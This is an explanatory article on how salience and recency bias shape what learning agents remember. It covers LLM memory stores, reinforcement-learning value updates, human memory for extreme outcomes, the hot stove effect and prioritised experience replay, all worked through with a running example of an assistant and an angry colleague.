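# Salience and recency bias in what learning agents choose to remember

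## What does it mean for an agent to choose what it remembers?

A learning agent acts, observes the results and changes its later actions because of them. The term covers reinforcement learners, programs that improve at a task through trial and reward, and language-model assistants that keep written notes about past work. Both gather more experience than they can reuse, so they follow rules that give some events more influence than others. The rules show salience bias when they give an event too much influence because it stood out, and recency bias when they do so because it happened recently.

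The word "choose" applies only loosely here. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of memory designs, distinguishes three arrangements. Designers can hard-code the rule, such as summarising every so many turns or deleting records after so many days. They can give the language model memory operations as tools and let it decide when to use them. Or they can train a policy for storing and discarding, rewarding it for success at the task. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Under all three arrangements, any rule for keeping things is therefore partly a forecast.

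Suppose an assistant has had 201 exchanges with one colleague. Two hundred were ordinary requests to book meetings, draft memos or fix a spreadsheet. In the 190th, the colleague was furious because the assistant had sent an unfinished draft to a client. The colleague now asks for a report for a different client. How much should the 190th exchange affect how the assistant handles this request, and how much will it?

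### Where experience can live

The shortest-lived place an agent can keep information is the context, the text a language model processes when it produces an answer. It lasts for one conversation, or less if the conversation gets too long for it and software replaces the older turns with a summary. When the session closes, the agent loses whatever it learned unless that has been saved elsewhere. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), a workshop for developers, addresses this problem.

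The fix is a memory store, which is text or data saved outside the model's weights and read back later. Entries stay until a person or a rule deletes them. Reinforcement learners have something roughly similar called a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they draw on for training examples. It usually lasts for one training run and has a fixed size, so new steps replace old ones once it is full.

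Memory can also be held in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A change to the weights lasts until further training alters it, and is hard to find or undo. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates external stores as the easiest kind of memory to audit and delete from, and weights as the hardest. Someone can delete the furious exchange if it is a line in a file, but if it has shaped the weights, removing it may take retraining, with side effects on other behaviour.

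### How one exchange gains weight

Selection happens at several points. Du writes the whole cycle as two equations:

a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

The agent's policy π chooses an action *a* based on the current input *x*, the goals *g* and whatever the read function *R* retrieves from memory *M*. The update function *U* then produces the new memory *M′* from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback *o* and any reward *r*. *U* may summarise, rank, merge or delete entries. Because memory affects actions and actions affect what is stored, one skewed entry can affect which entries come after it. *MEMOIR* (2026), a proposal for a memory system, adds that agents should revise their decisions about what to keep once they have seen the outcomes.

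Most events are never written to memory in the first place. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people and found that 2,050 of 22,971 queries, about one in eleven, had triggered a saved memory. Users had asked for only 4% of those. Salience, meaning how strongly an event stands out through surprise, emotional charge or the size of its outcome, is an obvious candidate for why some events are saved. 机器之心 (2026), in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's work, compares this with the brain, where chemical signals around an experience mark it as important, and reports that Claude can likewise tag salient events in its session logs.

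In Dash and colleagues' data, about half the memories held psychological information, and of those, 73% recorded desires and 14% emotions. So although the furious exchange seems likely to be tagged, the entry is more likely to be something like "wants to approve drafts before clients see them" than a record of anger. That is milder than the event and may still be an overstatement. One user who asked for bands like Nirvana got an entry saying that they liked Nirvana.

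Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found passing events recorded as lasting facts in a larger set of 7,051 ChatGPT memory entries. For instance, a question about a current cough became an entry about a persistent cough. They give examples but no count. Their totals also suggest that the writing step did not favour acute episodes, since symptoms were the main health disclosure in about 3.4% of conversations but only 1.8% of memory entries. The problem lay more in the wording, which left out that the events were temporary. The equivalent entry for the colleague would be "is quick to anger".

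Both studies cover ChatGPT's older saved-memories feature, which was no longer the default by September 2026. That feature saved entries during a chat in response to strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the feature's successor synthesises memory from many chats in the background, so much of the selection happens later.

Some systems also give each entry an importance score, often assigned by a language model, for how much the event matters. If the model rates ordinary exchanges 2 out of 10 and a furious one 9, every later step that uses the score depends on that single judgement.

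Consolidation merges or rewrites several episodes, the records of single runs or conversations, into shorter and more general memories. This can give an unusual episode too much weight. Two hundred ordinary exchanges may shrink to one line about calendars and spreadsheets while one angry exchange keeps its own line, which then makes up half the store. Consolidation can also do the opposite. Du warns of "summarization drift", in which each round of compression drops rare details, and gives a hypothetical example in which an instruction never to call the production database directly is lost by the third summary.

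Whether one angry message outweighs the earlier evidence depends on the rule for updating memory. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for a feature that rewrites a memory store offline, describes replacing contradicted entries with the latest value. This is a form of recency weighting, which gives newer or more recently used experience more influence than older experience. The angry message could therefore override fifty earlier signs that the colleague was happy for drafts to go straight out. The process also reads at most 100 past sessions at a time, so if each exchange is a session, a batch of the latest hundred makes the outburst one in 100 instead of one in 201. Operators can counter this with instructions, such as the documentation's sample instruction to ignore one-off debugging notes.

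Retrieval brings entries back into the context. The usual criterion is relevance, or how closely a memory matches the present situation. Systems usually measure this by comparing text embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A request to send a report to a client resembles the furious exchange more than it resembles most calendar bookings. If the exchange is one of five memories retrieved, it makes up a fifth of the recalled evidence. Some systems, including the 2023 Generative Agents simulation, also score memories on recency and importance, so the exchange can rank higher for being recent or important as well as relevant.

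Deleting some memories gives the remaining ones more weight. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simplest stores work first-in, first-out, deleting the oldest entries first. If such a store keeps only the latest 50 exchanges, the outburst becomes one in 50 instead of one in 201, because the 151 deleted exchanges were all ordinary. A rule that spares high-scoring entries would increase this effect, since the outburst would never be deleted.

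Training can do the same thing to the weights. If developers or a sampling rule pick the furious exchange ten times as often as any other, and nothing corrects for it, the effect is like having ten copies of it in the data.

### When unequal weight becomes a bias

Giving some memories more weight than others is not in itself a bias. Treating all experience alike can also hurt performance. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a study in which, once facts had changed, an agent that appended everything to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. A record of the colleague's old job title should therefore get less weight than a record of the new one, and a rule that weights them this way is working as intended.

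One-sided rules about what to record can also make memory less useful. According to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), another news report on Anthropic's experiments, forcing Claude to record only its failures reduced the benefit it got from memory. The report also compares a model that wrote 413 memory files while playing the video game Pokémon Red and won one badge with a model that kept nine files and won four. The difference may not be due to memory, because the second model was much newer and more capable, and might have won more badges with any filing system.

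Memory bias is a systematic difference between the influence an event has on an agent and the influence that the evidence and the task warrant. In principle, one can measure the event's actual influence by running the same request with and without the event in memory. The warranted influence is the change that a careful calculation from the same evidence would make. A difference between the two counts as bias only if it goes in the same direction over many cases, since a difference in one case may be noise.

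What the evidence warrants depends on the question. If the assistant has to guess whether the colleague will be angry today, one angry exchange in 201 suggests a chance of about half a percent. Assuming 20% because one in five retrieved memories was angry would overestimate that chance fortyfold. If the assistant is instead deciding whether to send this report without approval, and only eight of the 201 exchanges involved sending anything to a client, the relevant rate is one in eight. Asking first is then the better policy if a repeat of the disaster would do more harm than eight needless requests for approval, as it surely would. The assistant can therefore be right to let one exchange guide how it handles clients, as long as it doesn't let that exchange influence everything else.

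### Value and surprise in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning puts numbers on the same question. The *state* is the agent's current situation, the *action* is what it does there, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. The *value* of a state is the total reward the learner expects from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. One step of experience, a *transition*, consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. After each transition the learner can compare what it predicted with what it now has reason to expect. The gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

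δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *r* is the reward, *V(s)* the predicted value of the old state, *V(s′)* the predicted value of the new one, and γ the discount factor for future rewards.

Suppose the colleague has asked for a report, the learner values that state at 4, and γ is 0.9. In an ordinary exchange, the assistant sends the report, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 3.5. The TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 − 4 = 0.15, which is a small surprise. In the furious exchange, the reward is −10 and the next state is worth 2, so the TD error is −10 + 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −12.2. If the learner adjusts its estimate by a tenth of the TD error each time, the estimate goes from 4 to 4.015 after the ordinary exchange, or to 2.78 after the furious one.

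So the outburst moves the estimate about eighty times as far as an ordinary exchange does, before any rule has favoured it. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 201 exchanges were of this kind and that the colleague has not changed. The average over all of them is about 4.09, against 4.15 without the outburst, so the estimate should have fallen by 0.06, but the single update lowered it by 1.22. The overshoot is temporary, since 21 further ordinary exchanges bring the estimate back to 4. In the meantime, prioritised replay, which picks transitions for further study by the size of their TD error, would make the learner replay the outburst more often.

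### Remembered, acted on, lasting

People who worry about the furious exchange often run together three claims that need different evidence.

An agent remembers an event more if the event is more likely to have an entry in its memory, or if that entry is retrieved more often. We can measure both by counting, but the counts tell us little about what the agent then does. Du reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversations, fell to 40–60% on MemoryArena, where later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. Good recall did not guarantee good action, though failure to use memories does not explain the whole drop, because MemoryArena is also harder in other ways.

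A separate claim is that the event changes the next decision. Testing it requires comparing decisions made with and without the memory, all else being equal. Anthropic's Pokémon experiments come close. According to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of technical notes, Claude had written down a building on the wrong side of a mountain and kept falling off the same ledge. A run with the corrected note reached the next city, while a run with the wrong note and a run without memory never got past the mountain. The correct note evidently helped, but it is less clear whether the wrong note was worse than none, since both of those runs failed.

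The strongest claim is that the event's effect on the agent persists even after plenty of ordinary experience. This could happen if a process promotes a note into the text that every session loads at the start, since any mistake in the note then reaches every session. It could also happen if the agent stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. Du gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain software call always fails, and never discovers the error because it never makes the call again. Similarly, the 21 ordinary exchanges above repair the estimate only if the assistant keeps sending reports.

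Deleting the note and repeating the request in a fresh context helps show whether the agent's new caution depends on the note. If the agent goes back to its old behaviour, the change depended on the note, however long the note had been there. If the agent is still cautious, the caution has spread, either into the weights or into other entries the agent wrote while the note was in its context.

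## When does it pay to favour recent or striking experiences, and when does it mislead?

How long one bad exchange goes on influencing an agent depends first on how the agent averages its experience. The learner in the furious-exchange example moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. With a *step size* a between 0 and 1, the general rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

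Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, writes the update in the equivalent form (1 − a) × old estimate + a × outcome, which makes the forgetting easier to see. A new outcome enters with weight a, and each later update multiplies that weight by 1 − a, so an outcome from k updates ago has weight a(1 − a)ᵏ. If a is 0.1, the newest outcome has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and one from 50 updates ago about 0.0005.

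Suppose the estimate is 50 and an outcome is 100 points below it. The estimate drops by a tenth of that gap, to 40. If later outcomes are all 50, the shortfall shrinks by a tenth with each update, from 10 to 9, then to 8.1. About half of it is gone after seven updates, and 90% after 22.

Whether such forgetting helps depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose the colleague becomes stricter after 200 exchanges, so that results which used to average 50 now average 30. Twenty exchanges later, a plain average of the whole history has moved only 9% of the way to the new level, while a recency-weighted average with a step size of 0.1 has moved 88% of the way. If the colleague stays the same, the plain average does better because it gets more precise with every exchange. The recency-weighted average never gets more precise than a plain average of 19 outcomes, so after 201 exchanges its typical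 error is more than three times that of the plain average.

A smaller step size discards less old evidence but reacts more slowly to change, so choosing a step size means guessing how quickly that evidence becomes outdated. If the true level drifts at random, a standard result from filtering theory gives 0.1 as the best step size when the typical drift between outcomes is about a tenth as large as the noise in a single outcome.

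### Why a short memory might favour extremes

Unlike an agent that keeps a running average, an agent that decides by recalling a few past cases must choose which ones to recall. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, start from the observation that a small random sample usually misses rare disasters. Their example is Russian roulette with a six-round revolver, where survival brings a small thrill (+1) and death is scored at minus a billion. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine 51 of them to turn the game down 99.99% of the time. If the disaster had a one-in-a-million chance, they would need almost 700,000 to have a 50% chance of considering it at all.

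They propose *utility-weighted sampling*, where utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. The decision maker recalls each outcome with a probability proportional to:

probability of the outcome × distance of its utility from the mean utility

This choice at least approximately minimises the variance of the final estimate. But it depends on the mean utility, which is what the decision maker wants to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest using the average result of similar past decisions instead.

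Take an option that pays +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. The gain lies 0.51 from the mean and the loss lies 50.49 from it. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.505 in both cases, so the loss should fill half of the recalled sample even though it makes up only 1% of experience. (The two products are equal for any gamble with two outcomes.)

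A sample like this is deliberately unrepresentative, so the decision maker has to correct for it by weighting each recollection by its true probability divided by its probability of recall. The weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for a gain and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a loss. One recollection of each then averages (1.98 − 1)/2 = 0.49, the option's true expected value. With five recollections, the typical error is about 0.7, compared with 2.3 for five drawn at their natural frequencies. Without the correction, one gain and one loss average −24.5, and the decision maker turns down a worthwhile option. They would also think the loss is fifty times as common as it is. Reinforcement learners that replay surprising transitions more often than others need a similar correction, called importance sampling.

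The correction requires knowing how rare the striking event was. An assistant that keeps a note of the furious exchange but no record of the 200 ordinary ones has a biased sample that it can't correct.

Lieder and colleagues' own estimator needs less information. It weights each recollection by one over its distance from the mean, then divides by the sum of the weights. It can be badly wrong with very few recollections, because someone who recalls only losses will estimate −50 whatever the weights are. In the example above, a single recollection with this estimator is a loss half the time, whereas one drawn at random would be a gain, and lead to the right decision, 99% of the time. Russian roulette is different because the possibility of death should decide the choice. So when an agent can recall only one or two cases, favouring extremes helps if the extreme outcome outweighs all the ordinary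 ones together, and misleads if it doesn't.

### What people remember, and what they choose

People seem to remember extreme values better, whether high or low. In one of the experiments in Madan (2014), 67 students learned by trial and error which words were worth 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 points. They later recalled the 12-point words better than those worth 4, 6 or 8 points, and the 2-point words better than the 4-point ones.

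Madan, working with Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch, then tested whether such memories go along with risky choices. In the first of two experiments, 107 students chose repeatedly between pictures of doors. One gain door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 or nothing with equal chances. Two loss doors took points away in the same pattern. Afterwards the students named the first outcome that came to mind for each door. Among those who named a real outcome of the risky gain door, twice as many named 40 as zero. For the risky loss door, almost five times as many named −40 as zero. Students who thought first of the big win had gambled more on gains, and those who thought first of the big loss had gambled less on losses, even after the researchers controlled for the outcomes each student had experienced.

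A second experiment raised every outcome by 40 points, which made zero the worst result instead of the middle one. This time, 58 students named zero first for the low-value risky door, and only four named 40. Whether an outcome counts as extreme evidently depends on the other outcomes. In both experiments, the low extreme also had a stronger effect than the high one. However, memory and choice were only correlated, and the memory tests came after the choices, so we can't conclude from this design that the memories caused the gambling.

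Researchers still disagree about how far an outcome must stand out to have special influence. Holwerda and Newell explain in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?* that some accounts give this influence only to the best and worst outcomes, while others let influence grow with distance from the centre. Utility-weighted sampling is in the second group. Lieder and colleagues tested it by asking online participants how many American adults had gone through each of 37 kinds of event in 2015. The more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46). They overestimated murder by a factor of about 159 and underestimated moving home by half. But murder is also very rare and heavily reported, and either fact could inflate the estimates. People did not overestimate the frequency of serious injury or illness, which they rated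 almost as extreme as murder.

Extreme outcomes can have a lasting effect on choice. Guo, Simonsen and colleagues (2025), in *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, found the effect intact in a preregistered experiment with delays of up to seven days between learning and choosing. Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, tested whether early experiences have lasting effects. In their first two experiments, some people met risky doors that paid off well at first and badly later, and others met the reverse. Once the odds were equal, the groups ended up choosing alike. In a third experiment, an extra door with unusually high and low payouts had a lasting effect if it appeared early, but none if it appeared late. People seem to have kept revising their sense of how often things happen, but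 settled early on what counts as a big or small result.

The *peak-end rule* concerns memory for a single experience, and it combines salience with recency. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, describe a study in which people watched short and long versions of plotless films, from penguins at play to an amputation, and rated their feelings throughout. The long versions lasted three times as long. A weighted average of the most intense rating and the final one predicted people's overall verdicts well, and adding the film's length did not improve the prediction. In Kahneman and colleagues' own experiment, people put a hand in painfully cold water and preferred to repeat a longer trial that ended with slightly milder pain. If discomfort is 8 throughout the short trial and the long one adds a stretch at 6, the average of peak and end is 8 for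 the short trial and 7 for the long one, even though the long one contains all the pain of the short one plus the added stretch. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled the research on this rule and found that the effect was large and robust, and stronger than the effects of duration or of how an experience began.

People who learn from experience mostly give rare disasters too little weight. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) gave 250 students choices between a sure result and a gamble with the same average, in which one of the two outcomes came up 10% of the time. When the choice was between losing 4 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 40, students took the gamble 79% of the time, as if the big loss hardly counted. When the gamble offered a 10% chance of winning 40, they took it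 24% of the time.

The likely reason is that people rely on small samples. Three random recollections will miss a 10% event 73% of the time, and a model that drew three past outcomes roughly reproduced the choices. The extremeness of the rare loss only partly offset this neglect. In a second group the rare outcome was an unremarkable zero, and people neglected it even more, by 12 percentage points in one comparison and 18 in the other. If people recalled outcomes by utility-weighted sampling, they would remember the rare loss half the time and, in the theory's simplest form, be indifferent between losing 4 for certain and risking a loss of 40. Their actual choices were far from indifferent, so human memory appears to favour extremes much less than the theory recommends.

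### Which memories are worth replaying

An agent can have nothing useful to learn from an extreme event. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw's 2018 theory of memory replay accounts for this. The theory applies to brains, which reactivate past experience during rest and pauses, and to artificial learners that do something similar. It defines the value of replaying a memory as *gain* multiplied by *need*. Gain is how much extra reward the agent can expect from a situation if the replay changes what it does there. Need is how often the agent expects to be in that situation again, with later visits counting for less.

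In the running example, eight of the 201 exchanges involved sending something to a client. If that rate continues and the discount factor is 0.9, the need for client reports is 10 × 8/201, or about 0.4. Suppose replaying the furious exchange leads the assistant to ask before sending, and asking is worth 2 points per report. The replay is then worth 0.8. The other 193 exchanges have a need of 9.6, so a dull trick that adds 0.1 points to each is worth 0.96, slightly more than replaying the furious exchange. Replaying an equally shocking event is worth nothing if that kind of task will never come up again or if the replay doesn't change the agent's choices.

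Recent experience can be worth favouring even when the world isn't changing, because an agent is often about to return to where it has just been, which makes need high there. Mattar and Daw used need and gain to explain patterns in rats' brain activity. Need favours sequences that run forward from the animal's position, while gain favours sequences that run backward from a newly found reward. The formula is better as a standard for judging replay than as a procedure for choosing it, because an agent would have to carry out the replay to know exactly how much it gains.

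### How avoidance keeps a bad impression alive

A shock fades from a running average only with further updates, and an agent's own choices can prevent those updates. Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a hot stove again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, developed this observation into a theory of learning called the *hot stove effect*.

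Suppose the assistant can either send drafts straight out, which is worth 50 points on average, or ask first, which it knows is worth 45. It starts with correct estimates and a step size of 0.1. One of the first drafts it sends scores 100 points below expectation, and the estimate for sending falls to 40. Asking now looks better, so the assistant asks every time from then on and gets no new results from sending. The estimate for sending stays at 40, and the assistant loses an average of 5 points each time. Seven ordinary results from sending would have raised the estimate to 45.2, enough for the assistant to start sending drafts again.

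Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the early draft had done 100 points better than expected, the estimate would have risen to 60, the assistant would have kept sending drafts, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Agents thus correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell and March show that this biases learning against new options and against risky ones, which produce more bad results by chance. The bias arises even if the agent has no special memory for bad events and no dislike of risk.

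A learner can also come to underestimate an option by sampling it less after poor results, without avoiding it completely. Denrell considers a learner that tries an option twice, where the true average is zero and the standard deviation is 1. If the first two results average above zero, it takes ten more samples, and otherwise just one more. A first average of +1 then shrinks to an expected 1/6, because ten new results dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. Across all learners, the mean final estimate is −0.141, and 59% of learners end up below zero. Ideal Bayesian learners, which properly account for how much evidence they have, are right on average, but most of them still end up with estimates that are too low, balanced by a minority with high ones. The bias in plain averages fades as samples accumulate, provided that the learner keeps sampling.

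The evidence for the hot stove effect in people is harder to interpret, because reliance on small samples can hide it. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students choose 400 times between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points, with zero otherwise. Small samples should make the risky option attractive, since they often contain no zeros, while the hot stove effect should put people off it. The students took the risky option 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment by other researchers, and Fujikawa concludes that the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. Individual students varied widely, however. Eight chose the risky option less than 5% of the time, three of them only once, which is consistent with avoidance after a bad start. But two of the eight never tried it, so bad results cannot be the whole explanation.

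Feedback on the option not taken prevents the hot stove effect, because the agent keeps updating its estimate of that option whatever it chooses. Mason and colleagues' students saw what lay behind both doors, so the effect can't account for their choices. An assistant that asks before acting gets some of this feedback automatically, since a colleague who approves a draft unchanged has shown that sending it without asking would have been fine. In some settings, though, the extra information leads to worse choices. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, found that showing people their forgone rewards made them much worse at maximising long-term gains, because it drew attention to options with larger immediate rewards.

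Forced exploration can also reduce the bias. Madan's experiments included trials with only one door, which made everyone keep sampling doors that had started badly. Denrell's result implies, though, that forced trials remove the bias completely only if the total number of samples doesn't depend on earlier results. An agent that occasionally retries a disliked option while constantly using a favourite will be less biased than one that never goes back, but it will still tend to be too pessimistic about the disliked option until it has retried it many times.

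Slower learning also protects against the effect. With a step size of 0.04, the disastrous draft would have lowered the estimate only to 46, still above the 45 for asking, so the assistant would have kept drafting and found that the disaster was unusual. But Denrell and March point out that a slow learner also sticks for longer with options that really are bad.

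## How does prioritised replay decide what a reinforcement learner studies again?

An agent that avoids an option gets no new results from it, but it can still learn from the old ones. Reinforcement learners do this through *experience replay*. Every few steps, the learner draws a small batch of transitions from its replay buffer, recalculates their TD errors and adjusts its value estimates. A rare event can then contribute to many updates instead of one. Replay also mixes old and new experience, which helps because successive steps tend to be very similar, while standard training methods assume that examples are independent.

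The simplest rule, *uniform replay*, gives every stored transition the same chance of being studied again. DQN, a neural-network learner that matched human players on many Atari video games, used this rule. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes how DQN kept its latest million transitions and drew 32 of them for every four new ones, so it studied each about eight times on average. Under uniform replay, an event's share of the studying depends only on how often it happened. If the assistant's 201 exchanges were transitions in a buffer, the furious one would make up about one draw in 201.

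Sampling stored transitions uniformly is wasteful if the learner already predicts many of them almost perfectly. Schaul and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore proposed replaying surprising transitions more often. Their method, prioritised experience replay (PER), is still the standard example of a salience rule in reinforcement learning.

### Turning surprise into a probability

Ideally, a learner would pick the transitions it is about to learn most from. It can't know that in advance, so PER uses the absolute TD error, |δ|, as a stand-in. Good and bad surprises count equally. (Schaul and colleagues also tried favouring good ones, with inconclusive results.) Each transition *i* gets a priority *p(i)*, and the learner draws it with probability:

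P(i) = p(i)^α / Σ p(k)^α

The sum runs over every transition *k* in the buffer. The exponent α sets how strongly priorities affect sampling. At α = 0 replay is uniform, and at α = 1 a transition with twice the priority of another is drawn twice as often.

In a buffer of four transitions with errors of 4, 1, 1 and 1, uniform replay draws the transition with error 4 25% of the time. Prioritised replay with α = 1 raises that chance to 4/7, or 57%. With α = 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues chose for this version, 4^0.6 is about 2.3, so the chance is 2.3/5.3, or 43%, and each of the other transitions has a 19% chance.

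In this *proportional* version, the priority is the absolute error plus a tiny constant, so every transition keeps some chance of being drawn. A *rank-based* version sorts the transitions by error and gives the one in place *k* a priority of 1/k. Only the order matters, which limits the effect of unusually large errors. If the largest error in the example were 400 instead of 4, the proportional version would draw that transition 92% of the time. The rank-based version, at its usual α of 0.7, would draw it 41% of the time whether the error was 4 or 400.

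PER favours the newest experience as well as the most surprising. A new transition enters the buffer with the highest priority so far, because the learner has not yet calculated its error and should study it at least once. If a fifth transition joined the four above, it would have a 30% chance of being drawn, the same as the big surprise.

Recalculating a million errors at every step would take far too long, so the learner updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. If replaying the surprising transition halves its error to 2, its chance of being replayed again drops from 43% to 34%. The errors of the other three may also change, since all four depend on the same neural network, but their recorded priorities stay the same.

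In the running example, the furious exchange had a TD error of −12.2 and an ordinary one had an error of 0.15. With α = 0.6, the learner would draw the furious exchange 14 times as often as any single ordinary one, so it would make up 6.5% of all draws instead of the 0.5% expected under uniform sampling. The difference would be smaller in the Atari experiments, because Schaul and colleagues clipped rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1. With clipping, the learner would draw the furious exchange about three times as often as an ordinary one.

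### Early results, on a toy problem and on Atari

Schaul and colleagues first tested the idea on a problem they called the Blind Cliffwalk. The learner moves along a row of states. In each state, the right action moves it forward and the wrong one ends the attempt. Only the last step gives a reward. With 16 states, a record of every possible sequence of actions holds 131,070 transitions, and only one of them has a reward.

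A learner that replays transitions uniformly spends nearly all its time on ones it can't learn from yet. Prioritising surprising transitions lets it find the rewarding step quickly. Once it has learned that this step is rewarded, the step before becomes surprising, because it leads to a state the learner now values, and the process repeats back to the start. On the larger versions of the problem, prioritised learners needed orders of magnitude fewer updates than uniform ones.

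On Atari the gains were smaller but broad. Adding rank-based priorities to DQN raised its median score over 49 games from 48% to 106% of human level, and its score improved on 41 of them. Proportional priorities raised the median of a stronger learner, Double DQN, from 111% to 128% over 57 games. With them, Double DQN needed only 38% of the training time to match its earlier performance. Its mean rose from 418% to 551%, but one game, Video Pinball, dominated that figure. The two versions of PER did about equally well, which surprised Schaul and colleagues because they had expected the rank-based version to be more robust. They suspected that clipping had already removed the outliers.

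These were record scores in 2015, but later learners have passed them, often with PER as one component. *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer, 2025) lists twelve leading Atari agents from 2017 to 2024, ten of which used PER. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies PER to training language models and adds a preference for recent experience.

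### Correcting for the extra draws

Drawing some transitions more often changes what the learner ends up believing as well as how fast it gets there. Write *u(i)* for the update that results from studying transition *i*. Under uniform replay of *N* transitions, the average update is:

(1/N) × Σ u(i)

Under prioritised replay it is Σ P(i) × u(i), which pulls the estimates towards whatever fits the surprising transitions. The remedy is to multiply each update by a weight of 1/(N × P(i)). The probabilities then cancel, because P(i) × u(i) / (N × P(i)) = u(i)/N. This is importance sampling, the correction that utility-weighted sampling also needs. PER adds an exponent β that sets how much of the correction to apply:

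w(i) = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

At β = 0 there is no correction, and at β = 1 it is complete. The learner also divides all the weights by the largest one, so that they can only shrink updates and never enlarge them. For the four transitions above, with α = 0.6, this gives:

| | The transition with error 4 | Each transition with error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per draw | 0.434 | 0.189 |
| Weight at β = 1 | 0.435 | 1 |
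| Chance × weight at β = 1 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Weight at β = 0.4 | 0.717 | 1 |
| Chance × weight at β = 0.4 | 0.311 | 0.189 |

The full correction cancels the effect of the extra draws on average. At β = 0.4, the surprising transition still has 0.311/0.189, or about 1.65, times the influence of any other transition. (Its larger error also makes its updates larger, but that is equally true under uniform replay.) In general, if one transition's error is *k* times another's, its influence is k^(α(1 − β)) times as large.

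Drawing a transition more often while shrinking each update to compensate lets the learner correct a large error in many small steps instead of a few big ones, measuring the error again each time. This helps because a single big step in a neural network can disrupt estimates for unrelated states.

Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 and raised it steadily to 1 by the end of training. They reasoned that a small bias hardly matters early on, when the learner's behaviour and targets are changing anyway, and matters most near the end, when the estimates should be settling. They also tried the full correction throughout training on a few games. Learning started more slowly than without correction, but was less likely to settle too early on a poor solution, and the final results were sometimes better.

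Leaving the bias in can be useful if the stored experience is unrepresentative. In a side experiment on recognising handwritten digits, Schaul and colleagues threw away 99% of the training examples of 0 to 4 and tested on a balanced set. Prioritised sampling with no correction beat uniform sampling and came close to a learner given information about the imbalance. The rare digits stayed surprising for longer, so the learner studied them more, which improved its results on the balanced test. An assistant about to start a job made up entirely of client reports would be in a similar position.

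### The same bias as a change of goal

*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) shows that prioritising can also be described as a change to the *loss function*, which turns each error into a penalty. Training reduces the average penalty. The mean of the outcomes minimises the average squared error, while the median minimises the average absolute error and is unaffected by how far away an outlier lies.

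Fujimoto and colleagues proved that any uneven sampling scheme produces, on average, the same updates as uniform sampling with some other loss. Under squared error, the size of an update is proportional to the error. If the learner also draws transitions in proportion to error^α, the combined push is proportional to error^(1 + α), exactly as if the penalty were the error raised to the power 2 + α. With the correction included, and an original loss of power τ, the power is:

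τ + α − αβ

With squared error and a prioritisation strength of α = 0.6, prioritised replay has the same average effect as sampling uniformly and minimising the error raised to a higher power. That power is 2.6 without importance-sampling correction and 2.36 with partial correction (β = 0.4), and it returns to 2 with full correction (β = 1). Any power above 2 gives outliers more influence over the learner's estimate than they have over a mean.

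The furious exchange lowered the plain average over all 201 exchanges by only 0.06, to 4.09. If the learner replays these exchanges until its estimate stops moving, with up-to-date priorities and no clipping, the furious exchange lowers the estimate by 0.43 under uncorrected PER (to 3.72) and by 0.25 under PER with β held at 0.4 (to 3.90). Unlike the overshoot from a single update, this overshoot doesn't fade with further updates, because the learner keeps replaying the furious exchange. It shrinks only if the learner raises β, collects more ordinary experience or deletes that exchange from the buffer.

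Fujimoto and colleagues used the result to design two alternatives. *Loss-adjusted prioritised replay* (LAP) still draws large errors more often, but it limits the size of the update from each one and gives all errors below 1 the same priority. It needs no importance-sampling weights. The other method, PAL, samples uniformly and uses a loss that produces the same average updates as LAP. In the example, with α at 0.6, both methods would settle at about 4.13, giving the outburst slightly too little weight instead of far too much.

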